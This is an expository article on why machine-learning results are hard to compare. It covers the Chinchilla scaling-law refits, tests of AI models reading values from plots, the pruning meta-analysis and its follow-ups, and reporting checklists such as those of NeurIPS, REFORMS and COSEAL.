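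The loss was harder to recover because the figure showed it only by colour. Besiroglu and colleagues matched each dot to the colour scale, which ran logarithmically from 2.00 to 5.00 in 256 steps. Each step changes the loss by about 0.36%, which is 0.007 at the bottom of the scale and 0.018 at the top. They estimated their precision at about 0.01. The axis for model size had labels but no tick marks, so they assumed the centre of each label was level with its value.

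They recovered 245 runs and left out five with unusually high losses, in which large models had trained on very little text. Fitting the formula to the remaining 240 gave constants quite different from the published ones.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refitted value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
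| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 | 1293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The refitted B is five times the published value, but the higher β mostly offsets this. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the published constants predict a loss of 2.160 and the refitted ones 2.175. The optimal split of a computing budget between model size and training data differs much more. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted ones imply about 20, in line with the other two approaches and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

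The original paper also reported a surprisingly narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for a = β/(α + β), which determines how fast the best model size grows with the computing budget. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so one as narrow as the published interval would have needed about 240 × 50², or 600,000, training runs.

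### An optimizer that stopped too early

After the first version of Besiroglu and colleagues' study appeared, the original team confirmed an error in its own fit. Until then, digitisation was a plausible explanation for the disagreement, because Besiroglu and colleagues had only part of the data and had read the losses from colours. The original team had averaged the fitting error over the data points instead of adding it up. With more than 400 points, this made every improvement more than 400 times smaller, so the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values. It also stopped early when the team refitted resampled data to calculate the confidence interval, so the constants hardly changed and the interval was far too narrow.

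Sun and Xiao later checked the interval with a different figure from the same paper, which plots loss on an axis instead of showing it by colour. They recovered 115 runs and got an interval about 0.045 wide, compared with the published 0.001, so the coarse colour scale had not caused the disagreement. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the original solution, which again kept the constants from moving much.

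The Chinchilla paper rounds β to 0.28 in its text, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. For 100 billion tokens, the rounding multiplies the term B/D^β by (10¹¹)^0.0049, or 1.13, raising it from about 0.30 to 0.34. This error of 0.04 is about four times the precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read a loss from the colour of a dot. By their measure of fit, rounding accounts for about 87% of the gap between the constants printed in the text and their own. Copying a printed number can therefore introduce a larger error than reading a figure, if the formula that uses the number is sensitive to its last digits.

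### What later work says about the law

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes reported in the Chinchilla paper did not match its descriptions of the networks. A standard formula gave parameter counts that differed from the reported ones for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. They repeated the fit with three versions of the model sizes, and the best ratio stayed close to 20 in all three.

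They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Two of the distortions resemble mistakes in calibrating a logarithmic axis. Placing both calibration points too high or too low by the same amount multiplies every model size by a constant. In their tests, this changed A but left the exponents almost unchanged, so the recommended ratio shifted but did not vary with the computing budget. Misplacing only one point stretches the axis, which raises every size to some power s (apart from a constant factor), so the fitted α is divided by s. A slip of 3 pixels in 400 would change α by less than 1%, such as from 0.348 to 0.345, which is well within its standard error. Adding a constant to every size distorted the results more, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones.

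The choice of formula can matter more than errors in the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) starts from the same 245 recovered runs but fixes the exponents in advance instead of fitting them, and gets 36.4 tokens per parameter, with a stated uncertainty of 2.1. That uncertainty is small because it is calculated as if the fixed exponents were exact, and it does not cover the gap between 36 and 20.

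Predictions for much larger models are even less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four sets of training runs, including the ones that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. For each set, they looked for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the usual procedure, and used them to predict results at 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. Depending on the dataset, the predicted computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between equally acceptable fits. This is partly because the usual procedure doesn't always find the best fit. Even so, reading the dots more precisely would do little to narrow the range, since the data contain no runs of that size.

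Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, used digitised data to test one of the other two approaches. In Approach 2, researchers train models of several sizes with the same amount of computation, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point as the best size. Czech and colleagues recovered the data for Meta's Llama 3 models from a vector figure. They first repeated Meta's calculation and got an exponent of 0.5368, which rounds to the published 0.537. Anyone who digitises a figure can make a similar check, because data that reproduce a number printed in the paper were probably read accurately.

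They then fitted the full formula to the same data. Compared with that fit, Approach 2 recommended about 60% too many training tokens for a model on the scale of the largest Llama 3. They estimate that following this advice would waste 6.5% of the computing budget, or about $1.4 million (90% confidence interval $412,000 to $2.9 million).

### Can AI models read plots?

AI models that accept images can now do much of this work without anyone clicking on points. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them in *PlotGround* on 1,119 questions about figures from 1,066 biology preprints. Each question asked for one plotted value, such as the height of a bar, and the team calculated the correct answer from data that the figure's authors had released.

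The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the correct value for 87.5% of the questions and within 2% for 73.8%. For a benchmark score of 80, a 2% error is 1.6 points, which is larger than many claimed gains. If the true scores of two methods are 80 and 82 and each reading is within 2%, the gap between the readings could be anywhere from −1.2 to 5.2 points.

These percentages don't carry over directly to machine-learning plots. A model might read a plot with a narrow axis range more accurately than a bar chart that starts at zero, because an error of 1.6 points on a 400-pixel axis from 60 to 80 would be 32 pixels. But it might do worse on learning curves, where ten lines may cross one another, because the PlotGround questions favour large, uncrowded marks.

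A careful person would avoid some of these mistakes. On an axis labelled from 0 to 4 in steps of one, a bar reached 4.99, almost a full step past the last label, but eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4. Models also made mistakes on logarithmic axes, where one read 252.59 as 300, an error of 19% that looks small on the plot.

People using WebPlotDigitizer checked all 1,205 candidate questions for the benchmark. For about 89%, they had no difficulty with the figure and their reading was within 2% of the calculated answer. However, they could see that answer, so their accuracy can't be fairly compared with the models'.

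### Source tables and automatic tools

The PlotGround team also gave Claude Code, a coding agent, 500 reworded questions and the text of each paper. Its answers were within 5% for 90.0% of the questions when it had the figures and 97.4% when it had the source tables. Using tables cut the cost by 72%. With figures, the agent usually enlarged the relevant part of the image and measured pixel positions. Among its answers within 5%, the median error was 0.39%, or about 0.3 points on a score of 80, so models can read some plots precisely if they have the tools and time to measure.

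*From Papers to Property Tables* (Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference when a language model collected data from 30 articles about metals. The model was right for 94.9% of the values it took from text and tables and 83.5% of those it read from figures, with a tolerance of only 0.5%. The agreement between the two studies makes it more likely that tables are generally read more accurately than figures, although neither study used machine-learning papers.

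Carstensen's tests on computer-generated charts show how much the tolerance matters. They compared DePlot, an older model built specifically for charts, with language models of the kind used by PlotPick, a program that extracts data from many figures at once. PlotPick itself was not tested. The table gives scores for three systems on charts from PlotQA. The score combines how many of the plotted values a system found with how many of its answers were right.

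| System | Within 1% | Within 2% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| DePlot | 82.8% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.4% | 55.9% | 70.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash is slightly ahead of DePlot at 5%, and they tie at 1%. DePlot was trained on other PlotQA charts, which may explain its precision here. The score doesn't account for which series a number belongs to, so a system isn't penalized for swapping two curves. That mistake would be especially serious in a comparison of two methods, because it would reverse the sign of the gain.

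The first version of Carstensen's paper reported that every language model beat DePlot on both benchmarks. For 427 of the 529 PlotQA charts, the scoring program had compared the answers with the category labels, which were years, instead of the plotted values. After the correction, four of the six language models tested on PlotQA scored below DePlot, and Carstensen withdrew the claim.

Some automatic tools fail without warning. *A low-cost LLM method to extract lifespan curves from published articles* (2026) tested SurvdigitizeR, a program that reads survival curves. The program read 14 plots well but was badly wrong on nine others. It merged curves that touched, failed to separate black-and-white curves and read annotations as data. Comparing its results with a language model's reading of the same plots caught all the large errors. Reading a figure with two different methods is therefore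 a better safeguard than repeating one method, which may fail in the same way each time.

### When the figure itself is wrong

While checking their benchmark questions, Zhang, Li and colleagues found eight figures that seem to contradict the data released with them. In one, a bar should have reached 8.28 but ended at about 7.7, although the axis continued to 8. Another, a survival plot, showed one group of animals dying out first, but in the individual records a different group did. The team could not explain the differences and left these figures out of the benchmark.

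There were probably more than eight contradictions among the figures the team considered. An earlier step had discarded questions when a model's reading differed from the calculated value by 15% or more, because a gap that large could mean the team had matched the figure to the wrong table. That step would also have removed badly misdrawn figures.

GPT-5.6 Sol's answers matched the drawing in all eight cases, as an accurate reading should. If the released table is correct, even a precise reading of such a figure gives the wrong baseline score. The mistake could also be in the table, and measuring the figure again cannot show which is right. A researcher can look for the same result in the paper's text, or recalculate it from the raw data if they are public.

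## A field where every difference occurred: 81 papers on neural network pruning

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by removing some of its weights. Researchers usually train a large network, score each weight and set the lowest-scoring weights to zero. The simplest score is the weight's magnitude, ignoring its sign. Researchers then train the remaining weights a little longer to recover the lost accuracy (fine-tuning), and may repeat the pruning and fine-tuning several times. Some methods remove individual weights, while others remove whole filters or layers, which usually reduces accuracy more but makes the network faster on ordinary hardware.

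In *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) combined the results of 81 papers to find out which pruning method is best for making a network smaller. They concluded that it is impossible to tell from the published numbers.

### Gathering the papers

The collection started with widely cited pruning papers, the papers that cite them, and pruning papers from the latest proceedings of five large conferences. It was then expanded to include every pruning paper that a paper already in it used as a comparison. This gave 79 papers from 2010 onwards and two classics from the early 1990s. Including the comparison papers matters because the main finding is about missing comparisons. Without them, a paper could seem to compare its method with nothing just because its competitors were outside the collection.

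Many of the papers report only the share of the network removed and the change in accuracy. To put such results on the same axes, Blalock and colleagues treated all networks of one type as if they had started from the same model. They estimated each pruned network's size by multiplying the share of weights that remained by the median starting size in the literature. If the median is 25 million weights and a team kept 20% of its network's weights, the result appears at 5 million. They call this method imperfect, and their own experiments later showed why.

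### Few shared tests

The 81 papers used 49 datasets and 132 network architectures, in 195 combinations. The most common combination, the VGG-16 network on ImageNet, appears in only 22 papers. The chance that two papers picked at random both used it is about 7% (22/81 × 21/80). Three of the six most common combinations involve MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that simple models can classify with over 99% accuracy, so readers may learn little about harder tasks from those results.

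More than a quarter of the papers don't compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compare it with only one. Dozens of the methods were never tested again in any later paper in the collection.

A single score also can't summarize a pruning method, because accuracy falls as more weights are removed. If one paper reports 92% accuracy at half the original size and another reports 90% at a quarter, neither method is clearly better. Most papers reported three or fewer points on the curve of accuracy against size for each network, and often only one. Blalock and colleagues plotted the results for the four most common combinations of dataset and network outside MNIST, but only 37 of the 81 papers had results for any of them. Newer methods did not consistently beat older ones in these plots.

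A few broad conclusions still held. Pruning can greatly shrink a network with little loss of accuracy, and many methods beat random removal when they remove a large share of the weights. Switching to a better architecture generally helps more than pruning.

### Compression ratios and operation counts

Papers also used the same terms for different quantities. Suppose a team reduces a network from 10 million weights to 2 million.

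| Term | What authors mean by it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | Original size divided by new size | 5 |
| Compression ratio | One minus new size divided by original size | 0.8 |
| Pruned % | Share of weights removed | 80% |
| Pruned % | Share of weights remaining | 20% |

A reader who misunderstood "20% pruned" would think that the network still had 8 million weights.

Papers also report different operation counts for the same network. An operation count is the number of multiplications and additions needed to process one input, and papers use it to estimate speed. For the unpruned AlexNet on ImageNet, one paper gives 371 million operations, another 724 million and a third 1,500 million. The third count may be about double the second because it treats a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations instead of one, but most papers don't give their formula.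 If a pruned AlexNet needs 300 million operations, its estimated speedup is 1.2, 2.4 or 5.0, depending on which original count is used. Within a paper, much of this difference cancels out if the team counts operations the same way for the original and pruned networks.

Even with clear definitions, two networks pruned to the same size can differ in speed. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, some weights are used at many positions in the image and others only once. An invented network might have 100 weights that are each used in 100 operations and 900 that are each used in one, for a total of 10,900 operations. Removing half of each group halves the size and doubles the speed. Removing 500 of the 900 weights that are used once also halves the size, but it leaves 10,400 operations, so the network is only 1.05 times as fast as before.

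The ranking of two pruning methods can reverse depending on whether they are compared at the same model size or the same theoretical speedup. Blalock and colleagues compared global magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights anywhere in the network, with layerwise pruning, which removes the smallest weights in each layer separately. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, global pruning was more accurate at a given size, but layerwise pruning was more accurate at a given theoretical speedup.

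### Two starting models

Teams often start with different trained copies of the same architecture. To see whether this matters, Blalock and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, one with a learning rate of 0.001 (Weights A) and one with 0.0001 (Weights B). They pruned each copy with both the global and layerwise methods, keeping everything else the same. The two methods gave similar accuracy from Weights A, but global pruning was more accurate from Weights B at high compression.

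Papers usually try to correct for different starting models by reporting the change in accuracy instead of the final accuracy. The correction failed in this experiment, because layerwise pruning from Weights B looked better by this measure than global pruning from Weights A, even though layerwise pruning never beat global pruning when both started from the same weights.

Subtracting the starting accuracy accounts for how accurate the networks were before pruning, but the correction works only if a given method lowers the accuracy of every starting model by the same amount. A network with many weights close to zero, for example, may lose less accuracy than others when those weights are removed.

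The experiment used one small architecture and two deliberately different training runs, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often it does. The same error is easy to see in a language model with eight billion parameters, using figures from *Small LLMs* by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026). They pruned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a model with the same architecture that they had trained themselves on much less text. SparseGPT and Wanda are widely used methods that remove individual weights. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks after each method removed half of the weights, before any further training.

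| | Meta's model | Xu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 74.0% | 68.6% |
| SparseGPT | 67.5% (−6.5) | 65.4% (−3.2) |
| Wanda | 67.0% (−7.0) | 64.3% (−4.3) |

SparseGPT is slightly ahead on both models. But suppose one paper had applied SparseGPT to Meta's model and another had applied Wanda to the other model. The losses would be 6.5 and 4.3 points, and Wanda would seem better by 2.2 points. That apparent lead has two parts:

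6.5 − 4.3 = (6.5 − 7.0) + (7.0 − 4.3) = −0.5 + 2.7

The first part is the effect of the method on Meta's model, where Wanda is half a point worse than SparseGPT. The second part, more than five times as large, is the effect of moving Wanda to the other starting model. Dividing by the starting accuracy doesn't help either, since Wanda would look better, keeping 93.7% of it compared with 91.2% for SparseGPT.

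SparseGPT's half-point lead on Meta's model is small enough to be chance. The 2.7-point effect of the starting model is much harder to explain by chance, although Xu and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between runs.

### Variation from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is another source of differences. Blalock and colleagues compared two groups of published results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In the first group, every team removed the weights with the smallest magnitudes, but the teams used different code, pruning schedules and fine-tuning. The results in the second group came from different pruning methods. Accuracy varied nearly as much in the first group as in the second.

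The methods probably matter even less than this suggests, because the teams in the second group also fine-tuned in their own ways. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add. With invented standard deviations of 0.9 points in the first group and 1.0 in the second, the methods would account for a standard deviation of only √(1.0² − 0.9²), or about 0.44 points. Since methods often changed accuracy by much less than one point, a small difference in fine-tuning could change which one looked better.

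### ShrinkBench

To make controlled re-runs easier, Blalock and colleagues released ShrinkBench, a software library for testing pruning methods. A researcher supplies the rule for choosing which weights to remove. The library applies it to standard trained networks, fine-tunes them all in the same way, and calculates accuracy, size and theoretical speedup for different seeds and amounts of pruning. It comes with five simple baselines: random removal, and global and layerwise versions of two scores, a weight's magnitude and its magnitude multiplied by its gradient.

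With these baselines, the team pruned more than 800 networks and found that the ranking of methods depended on the network and the compression ratio. On a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the global gradient method was best at compression ratios below 10 but fell behind global magnitude pruning above that. It consistently beat layerwise magnitude pruning on that network but consistently lost to it on ResNet-56. Chance mattered most near the point where accuracy collapses. At a compression ratio of 16, two runs of the global gradient method with different seeds reached 88% and 61% accuracy.

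They therefore recommend testing each method at five or more compression ratios, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which leave from 50% down to about 3.1% of the weights. They also recommend using at least three combinations of dataset and architecture, not counting MNIST, and reporting both compression ratio and theoretical speedup.

An especially useful baseline in their checklist for new pruning methods is random or magnitude pruning that removes the same share of each layer as the new method. A new method may do well because it is better at choosing which weights to remove or because it divides the cuts better between layers. If this baseline does equally well, the choice of weights added nothing. The checklist also covers whether researchers took each competing method's score from a paper, reused its code or wrote their own version.

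### A better learning rate for an old method

Three years later, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) showed how much fine-tuning could change the field's apparent progress. It re-examined L1-norm pruning, a basic method from 2017 that removes the filters whose weights have the smallest total magnitude. The original paper fine-tuned for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) at a learning rate of 0.001. The later papers it lists all fine-tuned for longer, mostly for 25 to 180 epochs, and usually started with a learning rate ten times as high.

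Wang and colleagues ran the old method with 90 epochs and a starting learning rate of 0.01. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 75.24% accuracy with a theoretical speedup of 2.31x. HRank, from 2020, had reported 74.98% with a speedup of 1.78x.

This comparison now gives the old method an advantage over some competitors, because the team copied their scores and several of them had much less fine-tuning. The fairest comparison is with GReg, a 2021 method that used the same number of epochs and learning rates. At the same speedup, its two versions scored 75.16% and 75.36%, one below the old method and one above it, both within about 0.1 points.

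To find out why the learning rate mattered so much, Wang and colleagues pruned ResNet-34 on 100 of the ImageNet classes. In one test, they removed 95% of the filters in the pruned layers and fine-tuned the network for 60 epochs. Accuracy was 70.5% with a learning rate of 0.001 and 77.8% with 0.01. After another 180 epochs at the lower rate, accuracy reached 77.3%. The higher rate had mostly made training faster, and the 60-epoch run at the lower rate had stopped before the network recovered. Pruning makes a network harder to train, so small learning rates and short fine-tuning were a bad combination. Researchers had chosen both to preserve what the network had already learned.

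ShrinkBench's ImageNet experiments also used 20 epochs of fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate of 0.001, the same settings that had held back L1-norm pruning. Every method used these settings, but their ranking might change with longer fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues propose crediting a pruning method only for gains from the pruning step. Most papers at the time made sure only that competing methods started from the same model. Wang and colleagues recommend using the same fine-tuning as well. When two methods come with different fine-tuning recipes, they suggest testing each method with both recipes. A method that wins both times is probably better. If the winner changes, the pruning method and the recipe interact, and Wang and colleagues would give more weight to the comparison with the higher scores.

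The definition of "equal" also affects whether pruning is worthwhile. The alternative is to train a small network of the same shape as the pruned one from random weights. This gave 76.7% in the test with 95% of filters removed.

| What both approaches share | Best pruned network | Lead over training from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| The whole learning-rate schedule | 77.6% | +1.0 |
| Total epochs, with a higher rate allowed after pruning | 79.6% | +2.9 |
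| Total computation | 75.8% | −0.9 |

Only the middle result is clearly larger than the variation between runs. It also comes from the least strict comparison, because nobody tuned the learning rate for the network trained from random weights.

### Has comparison improved?

Controlled comparisons have become easier to find. In *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 16 methods that remove whole parts of a network. They pruned each network to a set operation count and used the same fine-tuning for all the scoring rules. Across the 645 experiments, no method was best in every setting, but simple magnitude scores usually ranked in the top five.

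According to Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B is the language model most commonly pruned, and 50% is the standard amount to remove. They compared six methods using the same training text and chose the learning rate for each run separately from five values. After pruning their own model, they trained it on another 50 billion tokens. All the pruned models beat networks of the same shape trained from random weights on the same 50 billion tokens.

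But the unpruned model had already been trained on 200 billion tokens. When the networks with random starting weights were trained on the full 250 billion, one scored 1.8 points higher than the model that had lost whole layers, and another scored 0.9 points lower than the Wanda model. As in the vision experiments, the value of pruning depends on which budget the comparison holds equal.

Training after pruning can still hide or create differences between methods. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) pruned language models and then adjusted the remaining weights a few layers at a time, so that each part's output stayed close to the original model's. Before this repair, Wanda beat magnitude pruning by 18.2 points on a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters (69.3% against 51.1%). After it, Wanda led by 0.9 points. Much of Wanda's advantage had come from causing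 less of the damage that the repair could fix. On LLaMA-2-7B, however, the same repair increased Wanda's lead from 1.1 points to 3.3.

Language models have added a new source of differences, the calibration data. Many methods run a small sample of text through the model to decide what to remove, and *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes there is no standard for which text to use or how much. Its method beats every baseline when the sample comes from the training data of the eight test benchmarks, but the paper says to expect worse results when the sample does not match the test.

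Averages can hide this effect. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) used Wanda to remove 60% of a model's weights with each of four calibration sources. The overall scores differed by less than one point, but scores for general ability and code each differed by about seven. Two papers that used different calibration sources could therefore report similar averages for pruned models with different abilities.

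The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. *UniComp* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested seven ways of compressing models on more than 40 datasets. After Wanda removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Even 40% overstates what the model kept, because it is an average of three tests that includes GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question. Accuracy there fell from 33.3% to 23.3%, which is no better than guessing but counts as keeping 70% of the score. On the other two, both mathematics tests, the model kept about 25%.

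Multiple-choice tests can make pruning look safer for another reason. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that heavily pruned models often still pick the right answer from a list when they can no longer produce it themselves.

Papers that introduce new methods are more uneven than these re-evaluations. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) reports that earlier papers used different testing software, so it compares the share of the original score that each model kept. This is a version of the correction that fails when starting models differ, and it can't remove a software effect that changes with pruning. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) uses the higher of two accuracy measures for each task in its main results, so two methods might be scored with different measures on the same task. The paper identifies this problem and recalculates everything with one fixed measure per task.

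Older habits persist in vision research too. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) compares its method with published scores instead of rerunning the baselines. It matches the architecture, dataset, amount of pruning and training settings to each earlier paper, which is more careful than just copying the numbers. But matching these details does not reproduce the earlier experiment's code or random variation. One of its tests uses LeNet-300-100 on MNIST, a combination common among the 81 papers that Blalock and colleagues had advised researchers not to count.

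## What authors are asked to report and release

Blalock and colleagues could not rank the pruning methods because the papers left out information that the original teams must have had. Conferences and research networks now publish lists of what authors should report. Six kinds of information would reveal most of the differences that make gains hard to compare.

| Information | What it helps readers detect |
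|---|---|
| Identifiers of the exact training and test examples | Missing clips, excluded patients, a changed test set |
| Search space and tuning budget for each method | A baseline that got fewer tries |
| Origin of every baseline score | Copied numbers from other conditions, stale baselines |
| Score for each seed | Gains no larger than the variation between runs |
| Output for each test item | Faulty answer parsing, and gaps that only a paired comparison can confirm |
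| Data behind each figure | Reading error, smoothing, drawing mistakes |

### One results table with and without the details

Suppose a paper compares a new image classifier with four baselines on 2,000 test images.

| Method | Accuracy | Lead of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 84.0% | |
| Baseline P | 83.5% | 0.5 |
| Baseline Q | 83.0% | 1.0 |
| Baseline R | 82.4% | 1.6 |
| Baseline S | 81.0% | 3.0 |

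A reader would conclude that the new method is the best of the five and that its lead over S is the most convincing. Suppose the authors then add some details.

| Baseline | Added detail | Lead after allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Score read from a plot; the data behind the plot give 84.1% | −0.1 |
| Q | New run with the same training images and tuning budget | 1.0 |
| R | Copied from a paper that used 45,000 training images instead of 50,000 | about 1.1 |
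| S | New run with one default configuration; the new method got 50 | perhaps 0.8 |

The correction for R assumes that error is proportional to the number of training images to the power −0.3, as in the earlier example. The correction for S assumes that accuracy varies between configurations with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the best of 50 configurations beats a single random one by about 2.2 points. A default configuration is usually better than a random one, so the true correction for S may be smaller. Determining it would require rerunning S with proper tuning.

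The lead over Q is now the best supported, although it is one of the smallest. The new method scored 83.8%, 84.0% and 84.2% with three seeds, and Q scored 82.8%, 83.0% and 83.2%, so the runs do not overlap. In the outputs of the two middle runs, the new method alone was right on 40 images and Q alone on 20, which gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for the gap. A reader with only the averages would have calculated a standard error of 1.2 points and dismissed the lead as chance.

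### The NeurIPS checklists

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, began a reproducibility programme in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes its three parts: a policy that encouraged authors to release code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers, and a checklist. Authors had to complete the checklist when they submitted a paper and again before publication.

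The 2019 checklist included "the range of hyper-parameters considered", the method for choosing among them, the number of evaluation runs and an explanation of any excluded data. Version 2.0, the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, added the number of training runs, which gives readers an idea of the tuning budget. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for a 2021 conference on language processing, had similar items and also included the validation score corresponding to each test score. A test score well above its validation score could be a sign that the authors chose their settings using the test data.

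NeurIPS now uses a broader checklist of 16 questions, which also cover ethics and social impact, and rejects papers that leave it out. Several questions bear on comparisons:

- Authors should specify training details such as "data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen".
- They should state the computing power that each run needed, and whether the whole project used more than the reported experiments.
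- Instructions for reproducing the main results should cover the baselines as well as the new method.
- Authors should say which version of a dataset they used.
- They should explain what their error bars measure, and whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

The question on computing power can reveal that a project involved a large search, but not which method benefited. Unlike the 2019 version, the current checklist doesn't mention the range of each hyperparameter. It also has no question about individual seeds, outputs for each test item, the data behind figures or where baseline scores came from. The invented paper could print only the first table and still qualify for a truthful "yes" on every relevant question.

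### REFORMS and the COSEAL guidelines

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a checklist of 32 items that 19 researchers agreed on. The checklist is for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as how well researchers can predict children's life outcomes. It explicitly excludes research on new machine-learning methods, though Kapoor and colleagues think some items could be useful there too.

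REFORMS covers where data come from more thoroughly than the NeurIPS checklist. Authors should give a link or permanent identifier for the dataset, say which samples they excluded and why, and describe every transformation of the data. These details would have helped the team that tried to rebuild patient samples from 28 papers on intensive care. They would not be enough for Kinetics, because research groups can cite the same dataset but have different clips.

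REFORMS has an item headed "Justification that model comparisons are against appropriate baselines". Under the accompanying guidance, authors need to explain how they trained and optimised the baselines, because a different selection procedure could leave the baselines weak. Other items cover tuning details, uncertainty estimates and a script that reproduces all the results. Such a script could supply the data behind the figures. REFORMS doesn't ask for the origin of each score, separate results for each seed or outputs for each test item.

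The guidelines from COSEAL, a research network that studies how to select and configure algorithms automatically, come closest to covering all six kinds of information. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to give every method the same tuning budget and to document the search in detail. One of its examples of bad practice is a team that puts 80% of its computing budget into fine-tuning its own method and very little into the baselines.

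They also recommend saving predictions on the test data along with the correct labels, "if storage space permits", and making collected data easily available. Researchers should release their plotting scripts and can put a full results table online if the paper has no room for it.

| Information | NeurIPS, current checklist | REFORMS | COSEAL guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training and test examples | Splits and version, no list | Dataset link, splits and exclusions, no list | Data and benchmark version, no list |
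| Search space and tuning budget | How authors chose settings, total computing power | Tuning details | Documented search with equal budgets |
| Origin of baseline scores | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Score for each seed | Error bars | Uncertainty estimates | Spread between runs, full results |
| Output for each test item | Not included | Not included | Save if possible, then share |
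| Data behind figures | Not included | Only through the reproduction script | Result data and plotting scripts |

None of the three asks authors to say which baseline scores they copied. The pruning checklist did, and Türkoğlu recommends it for reports on language models. Marking copied scores in an extra column of the results table would take a few minutes. Eimer and colleagues may have left out this request because they assume that researchers run the baselines themselves.

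The three also differ in how binding they are. NeurIPS can reject a paper that lacks a checklist. Kapoor and colleagues cannot enforce theirs, but hope that journals will adopt it. Eimer and colleagues say their advice is not a rule book and invite readers to challenge it.

### Did the NeurIPS programme change what authors report?

The strongest sign of change is the release of code. In 2018, fewer than half of accepted NeurIPS papers came with code. In 2019, 74.4% of the final versions did. Kapoor and colleagues cite this increase in support of checklists, but they give the 2019 figure as 75% and describe it as the share of papers that included materials with their submissions. The figure at submission was only about 40%.

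The checklist may not have caused the increase, because NeurIPS introduced its code policy in the same year. ICML, another large conference, also encouraged authors to release code in 2019, and 67% of its final versions included code. The NeurIPS figures also rely on the authors' own answers. At least one reviewer confirmed the code for 71.5% of the papers whose authors said they had included it at submission. For the rest, the authors may have answered wrongly or the reviewers may not have looked.

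Other answers suggest that authors interpreted the questions loosely. For 89% of submissions, authors said they described how they ran their experiments, but for 36% they said error bars did not apply. So for at least 25% of submissions, authors said they described their experiments but that error bars did not apply.

Thirty-four percent of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper. Pineau and colleagues also found that papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist tended to do better in review, but they warn that the paper's topic or the reviewers' expectations might explain this. They have no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of papers, and they leave open how accurate the answers are.

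Authors still have a reason to answer "yes". Under NeurIPS's general instructions, a justified "no" is perfectly acceptable. But according to the template's guidance on reproducing the main results, a "no" there "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". This guidance appears in the completed checklist in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026).

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) is a larger study of checklist answers, covering 3,124 papers from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Authors there completed ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which draws on the NeurIPS checklist and on *Show Your Work*, the source of the formula for the expected best score. In the main conference, authors answered "yes" more often to questions about reproducibility than to those about risks and ethics.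 The study mostly analyses the answers themselves, so a high rate of "yes" doesn't show that the details are in the papers.

### Checking the answers

At NeurIPS 2024, organisers tested a language model that compared authors' checklist answers with their papers. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) report in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* that authors volunteered 234 papers. Over 70% of those who answered a survey found the model useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. Of 52 responses about problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness.

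The assistant read papers but did not run any code. It could also be misled. Its evaluations became more favourable when the team rewrote the explanations accompanying the answers but left the papers unchanged.

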